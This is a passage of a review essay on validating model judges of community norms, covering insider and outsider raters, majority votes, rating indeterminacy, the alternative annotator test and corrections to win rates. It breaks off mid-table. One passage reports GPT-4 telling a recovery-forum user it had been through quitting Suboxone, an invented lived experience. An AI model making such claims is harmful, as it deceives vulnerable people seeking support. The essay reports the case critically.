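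The rewritten rules included exemptions and an order of priority, which may be why they helped. Training made the whole-list verdicts follow the separate ones, but Liao and colleagues say training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. A community that trains a judge this way has to decide which kind of verdict it wants.

Mittal and colleagues' judge would probably have reported fewer violations if it had been given all the norms at once. The effect might be modest for a real forum's rules, since 42 rules across five subreddits is only about eight each. Judging norms separately can also help avoid halo effects, in which a good overall impression raises the score on every criterion, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so by default for this reason.

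The content of a judge's criteria matters more than their layout. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), model judges used six hand-written checks to decide whether reports were sound. They passed 96% to 98% of correct reports whether the checks appeared as a checklist, a paragraph or a set of five-point scales. With an automatically generated checklist, they passed at most about 4% of correct reports.

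When asked for an overall judgement without any criteria, the judges were instead too lenient. They passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of reports that had missed a finding. A list of criteria can therefore make a judge more alert to errors, or make it reject almost everything. Under the strict standard that breaking one norm means failure, at least 95% of GPT-4's replies in the recovery forums would fail for not citing sources.

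### Showing people the judge's answer first

How much a judge's validation shows depends on the question that people answer. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts AI agents into simulated places such as a café, each with a hidden, arbitrary norm. For example, everyone might have to leave by the left door, and a red cross appears on anyone who doesn't. The agents write down what they think the norm is, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores each guess from 1 to 7 against the real one.

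To check those scores, the researchers recruited 31 people and excluded one who answered unusually fast. The other 30 gave 300 ratings. For each guess, they saw the real norm, the judge's score and its reasons, then rated how far they agreed with the judge. They agreed or strongly agreed 69.7% of the time, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

People's agreement with the judge's scores is weak evidence that they would have given the same scores. Someone who would have chosen 5 may agree with a well-argued 6, and the judge's reasons may draw attention away from something the judge missed. If the judge's scores were all a point too high, many people might still click "agree". The ratings also can't be used to calculate a kappa or a correlation, because nobody gave a score of their own.

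Arif and colleagues' design is better because their annotators chose a label without seeing the judge's. Li and colleagues could have asked people to score each guess before revealing the judge's score, or mixed in deliberately wrong scores to see whether people objected. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored its own guesses as well as those of six other models, so independent human scores would also have shown whether its scores were biased towards its own guesses.

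The simulation records whether an agent breaks the norm, so the main results don't depend on the judge. In a familiar layout, GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without a violation in 90.7% of tests when it was told the norm, and in 44.0% when it had to work the norm out. Claude Opus 5 did best among the agents that had to work it out, at 55.3%. These models were much better at following a stated norm than at learning one from the people around them, as most newcomers to a forum have to do.

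### What a list of norms leaves out

A yes-or-no check can record that a reply contains sympathy, but it can't easily record whether there is enough of it or whether it sounds sincere, so a reply can pass and still leave someone feeling unheard. Mittal and colleagues' annotators counted a single opening sentence about being in a tough spot as validation, and treated it as an error when the judge didn't. But when experts reviewed GPT-4's replies for risks, they criticised this same habit of following a brief sympathetic phrase with a long plan.

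An AI reply can be misleading because it follows a norm. GPT-4 told one person that it had been through quitting Suboxone, a medication for opioid addiction, and that it shared their frustration. A judge would correctly mark this as sharing lived experience, although GPT-4 invented the experience. The norm assumes that a person is writing, which didn't need to be stated before chatbots could take part. The prompt may have encouraged the pretence, since it asked for a reply that could be offered on the subreddit.

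Norms also conflict. Members of these forums call themselves "addicts" and describe being "clean", and the judge's instructions listed both words as examples of the community's own terms. But a US government institute on drug abuse considers them stigmatising, and the list of norms includes one against stigmatising language. A reply that uses either word can therefore pass one norm and fail another. Members may take the word as a joke among equals when someone in recovery uses it, but as an insult when a machine does.

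Asking for more information creates a similar conflict. The annotators thought a question about someone's drug use put anonymity at risk, but the experts faulted GPT-4 for guessing at people's circumstances when it could have asked. A good helper might ask only one careful question. Checking the two norms separately can't show whether a reply struck that balance. Adding up the norms a reply meets also gives a broken norm about sources the same weight as a broken norm about doses.

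Researchers can avoid writing norms down by comparing whole answers with people's own solutions. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026) uses 3,000 social dilemmas in Danish and checks whether a free-form answer reaches the same solution as members of a three-person panel. A panel can weigh tact against honesty in a way that no single rule describes. But the standard then depends on what those three people would do, and another panel might resolve the same dilemma differently.

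## Surveys of insiders, outsiders and divided communities

Some researchers show the same texts to people inside and outside a group. In these surveys, outsiders judge them differently from insiders, but insiders also disagree a great deal among themselves.

### What outsiders miss and what they exaggerate

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) started with 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. GPT-4o wrote hostile and harmless conversations around them, which brought the total to 6,822 posts. Then 828 people in the United States gave about 40,000 ratings of how toxic each post would be to the group it mentioned. Three members of that group and three outsiders rated each post.

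Insiders and outsiders disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when outsiders see nothing wrong with a post that insiders find toxic, and "amplified harm" when outsiders object to a post that insiders find harmless. Amplified harm was more common than missed harm for posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, and the two errors were about equally common for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Telling outsiders to be more lenient would therefore reduce errors for some groups and increase them for others.

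Much of the 27.5% disagreement may be noise. Agreement among raters (alpha) was only 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group. At that level, by a rough estimate, two sets of three raters from the same population would disagree on 20% to 27% of posts. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence that membership matters, because noise alone would produce about as much missed harm as amplified harm.

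Raters on both panels had to say how toxic a post would be to the group it was about. A Muslim rater could consult their own reaction to a post about Muslims, while other raters had to guess how Muslims would react.

### Moderation models compared with insiders

Suvarna and colleagues used the insiders' labels to score existing models on 669 posts and published each model's accuracy and F1. The approximate error rates below follow from those two scores if 40% of these posts were toxic, as in the whole dataset.

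| Model | Accuracy | Toxic posts it caught | Harmless posts it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% | 13% | 11% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6% | 22% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% | 50% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 89% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 94% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 82% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on insiders' labels | 75.2% | 79% | 27% |

The moderation tools Perspective and OpenAI Moderation missed most of what insiders found toxic. A model that called every post harmless would have been about 60% accurate, slightly better than Perspective. The general-purpose chatbots instead flagged nearly half of the harmless posts. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, which would matter a great deal to a forum choosing between the two kinds of model. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about today's models.

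Training on insiders' labels mainly reduced false alarms. Accuracy was 72.3% when the team trained the same model on outsiders' labels and 74.9% when they used a majority vote of both groups. Insiders' labels beat the majority vote by only 0.3 points, or two posts. Insiders also labeled the test posts, which favored the model trained on their labels. The experiment shows that a model can predict insiders' judgments somewhat better when trained on their labels, but it can't show whether those judgments are right.

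### Insiders disagree too

Suvarna and colleagues argue that insiders' judgements should be the gold standard for detecting toxicity. Two of the same researchers later worked on a study that complicates this view. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women about slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Six to nine people judged 100 posts for each slur.

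Alpha did not exceed 0.33 on any question. It was highest for whether a post was derogatory and close to zero for what kind of reclamation the post showed. Two annotators read a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. The annotators came from professional networks for AI researchers, so they probably had more in common than members of three whole communities would.

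The annotators also judged each post twice, once supposing its author belonged to the group and once supposing the author did not. For the slur against Black people, Perspective's scores differed by an average of 0.42 from the share of annotators who would report the post if a member had written it. The gap was only 0.14 when annotators supposed an outsider had written it. Perspective's scores thus fit the annotators' standard for outsiders, which is too strict for a Black user talking to friends. A chatbot belongs to none of these groups, so members would presumably hold it to the outsider's standard even when it copies their way of speaking.

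Shared membership can still bring people's judgements slightly closer together, though it seems to leave them far from a single community view. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, a 2025 comparison of emotion labels for African American English, insiders generally agreed with each other slightly more than outsiders did.

### Custom against preference in five countries

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) used a test called PACT to study disagreement about national customs. Each of its scenarios sets a local custom against a personal preference. At a family dinner in Ukraine, for example, a guest can finish the meal and compliment the host, as custom suggests, or leave some food to show satisfaction. Two hundred people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each judged seven of 63 scenarios. They said what they would do themselves and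 what most people there would consider appropriate.

| Participants' country | Would follow their own preference | Think following the preference is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |

Brazilians would often take a liberty that they expected others to disapprove of. South Africans would sometimes follow custom when they thought it was acceptable not to. The effect of the choice of question therefore varies by country, in both size and direction.

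Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues point to research showing that people see more variety within their own group than in others. The survey may also have contributed by telling participants which option followed the local custom. Someone in Brazil who knows nothing about Ukrainian dinners has little else to go on, so outsiders may agree because they all rely on that information, while people judging their own country can also think of hosts who wouldn't care about the custom.

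Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share of people who chose the more popular option, which tends to be high in small groups. If people chose between two options at random, that share would average 75% in groups of three and about 59% in groups of twenty. The comparison between home and foreign scenarios is therefore fair only if similar numbers of people judged each.

### What a majority verdict leaves out

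Suppose 60% of a forum's members find one reply acceptable and 95% find another acceptable. A model judge that labels both replies "acceptable" matches the majority each time, but in a forum with 1,000 members, 400 would find the first reply unacceptable and 50 would find the second unacceptable.

| | 60/40 split | 95/5 split |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Members who object | 400 | 50 |
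| Chance that two random members agree | 52% | 90.5% |
| Chance that three random members vote "unacceptable" | 35% | 0.7% |

The last row shows that the majority label from a small sample can also differ from the majority view of the whole forum. If 60% of members accept a reply and 40% object, at least two of three randomly chosen members will object about a third of the time. A model that correctly predicted the whole forum's preference would then be marked wrong.

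Close splits are common. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech. In the test set, about 43% of the disputed posts had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels. Annotators agreed that something was wrong with these posts but disagreed about how bad it was, which a majority label can't record.

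### Can models predict the split?

Borah and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini and five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models often chose the option that most people chose, but people usually favoured the custom, so a model that always favoured it would also match most majorities. Qwen, for example, matched the majority well on what people would do themselves, but it followed the preference in only 11% of cases, while people did so in about 27%.

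By that measure, Llama looks much better, at 24%. But for prompts that gave the model no nationality or age, the published errors equal the gap between a model's overall rate and the overall human rate. A model could therefore score perfectly by following the preference as often as people do, even if it did so in different scenarios.

Borah and colleagues tested whether models can identify which scenarios divide people. They had each model answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, then correlated how much its answers varied with how divided the human participants were. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. The models' answers barely varied across personas, with 91% agreement on what they would do and 96% on what was appropriate. Only about 22 people on average saw each scenario, so the human split is a rough estimate and even an excellent model could not have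 reached a correlation of 1. Still, 0.24 is too low for a developer to treat variation in a model's answers as a sign that a community is divided.

In CommunityBench, Lin and Wei test whether models can pick a subreddit's favourite reply and predict how approval is divided among the replies. The test has 12,149 items from 6,919 communities. The best model's ranking of the replies had a Kendall's tau of only 0.17 with the community's, and accuracy was lower for small communities than for popular ones.

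A model can get close to a community's distribution without being able to predict which replies the community prefers. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest average distance from the communities' distributions of all 17 models, but its tau was 0.01 and its top choice was right less than 10% of the time. It probably gave every reply a similar share, which keeps the distance small when opinion is divided. The communities' distributions are also uncertain, because Reddit publishes only a comment's net score and Lin and Wei had to estimate the upvotes and downvotes behind it.

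Models were much better at naming the community. GPT-4o chose the right one 84% of the time when it was given the replies and their estimated approval, and its accuracy was 92% as high without the approval figures. It could evidently recognise a forum from its topics and wording with little information about what its members preferred.

Lin and Wei also had three annotators check the model judges' verdicts on which imitated reply suited a community better. Where the annotators had a clear winner, the models' majority vote matched it 97% of the time. But the annotators were not recruited from the communities and were told to rely on a profile that GPT-4o had written. Their agreement shows that the models applied the profile as people would, but not whether members would recognise themselves in it.

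### Which people do models resemble?

A model that predicts one answer for a divided community may match the views of only some of its members. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with 100 American crowdworkers on 400 rules of thumb about everyday conduct. Each judge estimated what share of people would agree with a rule, choosing from five options that ranged from under 1% to over 90%. The researchers measured how many steps a model's answer was from the most common answer in each demographic group.

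The eleven models show a clearer pattern for age than for income. Nine were closest to people aged 18 to 29 and the other two to people in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to those earning under $30,000.

Both findings may be fragile. The crowdworkers' alpha was −0.03, so they agreed no better than chance on which rules were more widely accepted. A model could be "close" to young people just because both tend to pick the same point on the scale, whatever the rule. The layout of the prompt also had a large effect. On rules from r/confessions, Llama 3.1 8B was 0.77 steps from the human answer when the prompt gave a plain list of options and 2.56 steps away when the list included descriptions. The human ratings date from 2019 and 2020, and the models from 2024 or earlier.

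### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when developers discard disagreement among raters (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, AAAI 2026). They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies about gender, with about three raters per reply. They trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' replies.

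| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Averaging did almost as well, even though it reduces the ratings to one number, as majority voting does. If three people rate a reply's toxicity 2, 2 and 5, the majority vote is 2 and the average is 3, so only the average reflects the strong objection. The benefit may come from letting objections affect the label, which doesn't require keeping every rating separate.

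The unanimous condition is a weak comparison because it had far less training data, since raters disagreed on about 85% of the replies. The experiment measured toxicity, so it doesn't show whether people in the minority would find the resulting models fairer.

The raters' backgrounds mattered too, but less. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic replies, by 0.035, compared with a difference of 0.084 between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. Agreement within each group was the same (alpha = 0.38 for both women and men), and treating either group as having one view would have overlooked most of the disagreement.

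### Whose judgement should count?

The argument for having community members judge is that the norm is theirs. If a forum's regulars accept a blunt reply, an outsider who finds it rude is applying different norms from the forum's. Members also know things that they never write down. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), an annotator who had run workshops with community members applied the members' criteria as they would have. A second annotator, who had never met the members, took one criterion to forbid any embellishment.

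The main objection is that a community's members may not share a single view. Chance and colleagues' annotators disagreed about slurs aimed at their own groups, and users and moderators of r/ChangeMyView disagreed about removals. The choice of members for a three-person panel may therefore determine its verdict.

Supporters of outside judges argue that members can share a harmful norm. Members of a community that promotes eating disorders, for example, might approve of the most harmful replies. People also protect their own side. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), people with strong views on vaccination flagged 55.3% of abusive comments aimed at their own side and 49.4% of equivalent abuse aimed at the other. That bias is modest, and an outsider who dislikes the community would have it too.

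Outsiders also apply their own norms. In ModelCitizens, they often objected to posts about women or LGBTQ+ people that insiders thought harmless. A forum that followed the outsiders' judgement could silence the people it meant to protect.

The case for experts is that they can see harms that neither members nor ordinary outsiders notice. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that model judges should learn from experts' reasoning as well as their conclusions. They work with Forum AI, a company that builds such judges, so they have an interest in the answer. But they also say, drawing on research by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, that expertise can be trusted only when the subject has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback.

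Those conditions are the basis of the best objection to using experts to judge community norms. A clinician may find out that a patient relapsed, but hardly anyone finds out that a newcomer read a cold reply and never came back. Medical expertise is therefore a reason to trust someone's judgement of the dose in a reply, but little reason to trust their judgement of its tone. Experts can also be divided. When Goldfarb and colleagues' experts reasonably disagree and a larger group can't settle the matter, the team takes a majority vote, which discards the split.

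Community members have the strongest claim to decide whether a reply fits their norms, and experts have the strongest claim to decide whether it is medically dangerous. A developer should keep these judgements separate, because averaging them could give a middling score to a reply that members love but a clinician considers dangerous. A serious risk of harm should block a reply however well it fits.

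Deciding who counts as an insider is harder when a forum talks about people who don't belong to it. ModelCitizens uses "insiders" to mean members of the group a post is about, who may not belong to the community where the post appears. On a forum whose regulars enjoy jokes about Muslims, the regulars can say whether a joke fits, but Muslims who have never visited the forum can better judge whom it hurts.

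## Methods for explaining disagreement and for testing a replacement

When a model judge and a panel disagree, the remedy depends on the cause. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't correct a judge that is too lenient or settle whose standard should apply. Researchers therefore need to know why judges disagree before they decide whether a model can replace a person.

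### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose a forum member accepts a blunt reply and a model judge rejects it. One of them may have made a one-off mistake, or the model may be too strict in general. Both verdicts may be defensible, or the two judges may apply different standards. A single reply can't show which explanation is right, but each produces a different pattern of disagreement over many replies.

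| Source of disagreement | Observation that would reveal it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The same judge changes its answer on a second reading | More ratings per reply |
| Systematic bias | The errors lean one way, such as towards acceptance | Better instructions or a statistical correction |
| Several defensible answers | Judges who may mark more than one answer do so | A clearer question, or credit for either answer |
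| Different standards | Judges agree within each panel but much less between panels | A decision about whose standard counts |

Tiwari's data show how to rule out some of these explanations. Tiwari reports that the nine people's scores correlated at 0.967 on average, and the two small models nearly always repeated their own scores, so noise explains almost none of the weak correlation between the models and the people. Leniency alone doesn't explain it either, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The models must have ranked the answers differently, either because they applied another standard or because they couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, and agreement figures can't distinguish between those two explanations.

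A judge's bias shows in the direction of its errors. For *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial language models, one of the researchers labelled 504 answers without seeing the verdicts of two model judges. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the researcher on 91.4% of answers and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90.0%. When they disagreed with the researcher, DeepSeek tended to reject answers and Claude tended to accept them. Switching judges would change every system's pass rate, even though the two are almost equally accurate.

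### When two answers are acceptable

Most rating forms make people pick one answer even if two seem reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so a rater may find more than one rating correct. It compares forced choice, where each rater picks one answer, with response sets, where raters mark every answer they find acceptable.

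The two forums below, each with 100 members, give the same results under forced choice, assuming that members who would accept either answer split evenly between the two.

| Members who | First forum | Second forum |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "fits" | 60 | 20 |
| Accept only "does not fit" | 40 | 0 |
| Accept either answer | 0 | 80 |
| Pick "fits" when forced | 60 | 60 |
| Pick "does not fit" when forced | 40 | 40 |

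A model that labels the reply "fits" contradicts 40 members of the first forum and nobody in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices alone can't recover the response sets unless the question is so well specified that each rater has only one acceptable answer.

Forced choice can also create disagreement when people and a model would both label a reply borderline if they had that option. If people give the writer the benefit of the doubt and the model labels such replies as violations, their labels will differ every time.

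The rating format affects which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed 31% worse than judges selected with response sets.

In an earlier version of the study, Guerdan and colleagues compared five models on comments that people had rated for toxicity. The existing ratings were forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many raters who picked "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then measured how often each model's ratings led to the same decision to allow or suppress a comment as the human ratings did.

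| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge selected by forced-choice agreement | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.61) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.61) |
| 20% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.68) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.68) |
| 30% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.55) | Mistral Small (0.84) |
| 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.42) | Mistral Small (1.00) |

The right choice of judge thus depends on information that the forced-choice ratings don't contain. But the table is weak evidence that Mistral Small is a good judge. Its score rises from 0.06 under the first assumption to 1.00 under the last, which would happen if Mistral labeled nearly every comment toxic and the human standard shifted until nearly every comment counted as toxic under it too.

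Clearer questions also save money. In simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was enough to select judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item on a vague task.

### Asking raters for their reasons

Response sets show that a rater finds two answers acceptable, but not why. Researchers can ask raters to write a sentence giving their reason or to record a spoken one, as the native speakers who compared Indian health answers did. Two coders then independently sort the reasons into categories and report how often they agree.

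Raters' reasons can point to different causes of the same verdict. "I didn't see the second paragraph" describes a slip, "I thought you meant whether it was on topic" means that the question was ambiguous, and "we don't tell people what to do here" describes a norm. The people coding these reasons shouldn't know whether a rater agreed with the model, because otherwise they may find slips mainly among the raters who disagreed.

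*EVADE* (2025) uses explanations to separate mistaken labels from legitimate variation in a simpler task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If two labels each have a sound explanation, both can be valid. A label that nobody can justify is probably an error. Language models confirmed most of the labels that people had validated, but missed many more under a strict threshold for accepting explanations. This could be a serious problem for community norms, because a model may reject a member's reason only because it lacks information about the norm behind it.

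People also invent tidy reasons after making a quick decision, so a reason is better evidence when it predicts the rater's other verdicts. For example, a rater who objects to direct advice in one reply should also object to it in the next.

### The alternative annotator test

Even when researchers understand the disagreement, they still have to decide whether the model is good enough to use. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a yes-or-no test of whether the model represents a panel about as well as one of the panel's members does.

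1. Leave one person out of the panel.
2. For each item, measure how well the model matches the remaining people and how well the left-out person matches them. For labels, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label.
3. Give the item to whichever of the two matches better, or to both if they tie.
4. Test whether the model's share of items is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, which allows for the cost of human work.
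5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Count the people the model has beaten. It passes if it beats at least half of them.

In symbols, the model beats a person if the data support

model's share > person's share − margin

The recommended margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The choice of margin can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a panel of three experts rates 100 replies. Against each expert, the model does better on 10 replies, the expert does better on 18, and they tie on 72. Counting ties for both, the model scores 82% and the expert 90%. With a margin of 0.2, the model beats all three experts and passes, although it lost nearly twice as many replies as it won. With a margin of 0.1, it beats none of them.

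A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than a person, by a margin the researchers chose. The recommended margins are largest where human work is most expensive, but in a patient group, mistakes in the clinicians' judgements could also do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes as one consideration in setting the margin, and a community could reasonably use a much smaller one for judgements about safety.

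The test needs at least three people and 30 items. In most of the datasets, 50 to 100 items were enough with a margin of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.1. Some models failed no matter how many items people rated.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Adding four examples to the prompt usually helped, while asking the model to reason step by step often made it worse. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were the strongest models tested, so today's models might pass more often.

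One dataset contains experts' ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people. GPT-4o passed overall, but when the ten qualities were tested separately, every model passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five others, and none passed on the remaining four. The failures were often on qualities that take more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. A support forum would therefore need to test each norm separately.

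A model can also pass the test by giving the most common answer. When experts rated news summaries for consistency with the article, 89% of their scores were 5 out of 5. Mistral-v3 passed for consistency, probably because it also gave 5 most of the time, while better models used more of the scale and did worse on the test. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rare scores, which matters for any forum where nearly every reply fits the norms.

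### Panels whose members rate different replies

Volunteers rarely all rate the same replies, as the alternative annotator test expects. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, offer a version that only needs at least three human labels per item, whoever provided them. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the panel that includes it has an alpha no more than a small margin below that of the all-human panel:

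margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

If the human judges' alpha is 0.46, as it was among Gerard and Volkova's experts, the margin is 0.054, so alpha has to stay above about 0.41 when the model replaces one of the judges.

In simulations with known right answers and 100 items, the test passed 88% of models that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. The test is unreliable when people hardly agree, because its margin grows with their disagreement. A judge that answered at random sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

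They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Taking each model's best result from up to five prompting methods raised the number to 95, though some of the extra passes may be luck. Passing depended mainly on the task. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, and replacing one person with a model reduced it to 0.61 or lower.

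### A pass applies only to the panel that was tested

Both tests treat the panel's shared view as the standard, so a model could pass against crowdworkers who have never read a forum and still be a poor judge of what the forum's members accept. On the news summaries, expert and crowd ratings were almost unrelated, so passing against one panel would be very little evidence that a model would pass against the other. Calderon and colleagues also warn that researchers could choose weak annotators to make a model look good.

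A model can pass a test against a panel drawn from the right community without representing the views of everyone on it. Omar and colleagues simulated a panel with a larger and a smaller group that held different views. Models that followed the larger group usually passed, while those that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated.

They found the same problem in real ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed the test against the whole panel, but when the researchers ran it separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed with the Latinx raters. One failure in 13 tests could be chance, and the three models' failures aren't independent because all three were tested against the same human labels. Still, testing only against the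 whole panel would not have revealed these failures.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a statistical adjustment for panels that don't match the people who will use a system. It combines human ratings with ratings from a model that plays personas of different backgrounds. The personas can be imperfect, but they have to be informative to help much. In Borah and colleagues' study of customs, personas hardly changed the models' answers, so for community norms, recruiting the people missing from the panel would be safer.

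### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

A model that passes these tests may still report the wrong win rate. Suppose experts compare systems A and B and prefer each half the time. A model judge errs on 18% of the pairs where the experts prefer A and on 25% of the pairs where they prefer B. Its win rate for A is

0.50 × 0.82 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.535

The judge matches the experts on 78.5% of pairs, about the same as the 78.4% that Gerard and Volkova report for their judge, but it gives A a 7-point lead that doesn't exist. Collecting more model judgements would make this false lead look more certain. With 10,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from 52.5% to 54.5%, which excludes 50%.

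*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

corrected win rate = (reported win rate + accuracy on B − 1) / (accuracy on A + accuracy on B − 1)

Accuracy on A is the share of pairs that the judge gets right when the experts prefer A, and accuracy on B is the share it gets right when they prefer B. Here the correction gives (0.535 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.82 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.285 / 0.57, which equals the true rate of 50%.

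Researchers must estimate the two accuracies from a sample of expert judgements. The table shows roughly how uncertain the corrected win rate would be if the experts preferred A in half of the sampled pairs and the model had judged enough other pairs to make its own sampling error negligible.

| Pairs rated by experts | 95% interval for the corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30% to 70% |
| 200 | 40% to 60% |
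| 1,000 | 46% to 54% |

With 200 pairs, the correction removes the bias but leaves an uncertainty of plus or minus 10 points. If those pairs are a random sample, the experts' votes alone would estimate A's win rate to within 7 points. We can get a slightly more precise estimate, to within about 6 points, by taking the model's overall estimate of A's win rate and adding the average difference between the experts and the model on those pairs. The correction formula is therefore most useful when the expert sample isn't random, for example because researchers added extra pairs of a rare kind.

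The denominator measures how much better than guessing the judge is. If the judge's accuracies were 0.60 and 0.55, it would be only 0.15, and dividing by it would make an error in the numerator almost seven times larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against reusing one set of error rates for several systems, because this creates bias that can also become severe when the denominator is small.

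The error can be large even with a good denominator. Suppose system C replaces B, the experts still split evenly, and the judge gets 85% of C's wins right, compared with 75% of B's. The judge would then report a win rate of 48.5% for A. A developer who corrected this using the old error rates would get 41%, which is much further from the true rate of 50%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction carefully to reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of review points as similar or not. On a labelled set of 164 pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers resampled both the papers and the error rates for their confidence intervals, and they acknowledge that the correction assumes constant error rates across pairs. The false alarm rate of 3.2% comes from only three errors, so the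 true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. If few pairs are similar, that uncertainty could be as large as the share of similar pairs the researchers wanted to measure.

### How many items people need to rate

The number of items that both people and the model must rate depends on the question. About 100 items with three human ratings each are often enough to test whether the model can replace human raters, but estimating a corrected win rate to within a few percentage points takes around 1,000. When one kind of verdict is rare, the number of rare cases matters more than the total. If 5% of a forum's replies break a norm, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten violations.

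In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), models checked a grammar test for faulty items. They caught only 9% to 20% of the faulty items, while a single person caught 47%. Yet the models matched the majority of a separate group of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of all items, slightly more than a five-person panel did (93.4%). Only 5.5% of the items were faulty, so a judge that approved everything would have matched the majority on 94.5% of items.

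Researchers can add rare cases to a test sample. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a model judge to help check whether citations were real. The first check found 96% accuracy, which couldn't rule out a judge that called every citation real. A second check used 150 citations chosen to include many fake ones, and the system caught 78% of the 73 fakes. One person provided all the human labels, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

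Another way to save effort is to concentrate on items where two model judges disagree. *Damage Predicts Recovery* labelled 504 of the 3,000 answers that both models had judged, taking all 252 disagreements and a sample of 252 agreements. A check limited to disagreements would have missed most of DeepSeek's errors, because the published percentages imply that about 60% of them were on answers where the other model had made the same mistake.

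### What a validation report should state

According to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), developers usually validate model judges by raw agreement, which does not correct for agreement by chance. A reader needs more than raw agreement to decide whether a judge would suit another community.

| Part of the report | What it should state |
|---|---|
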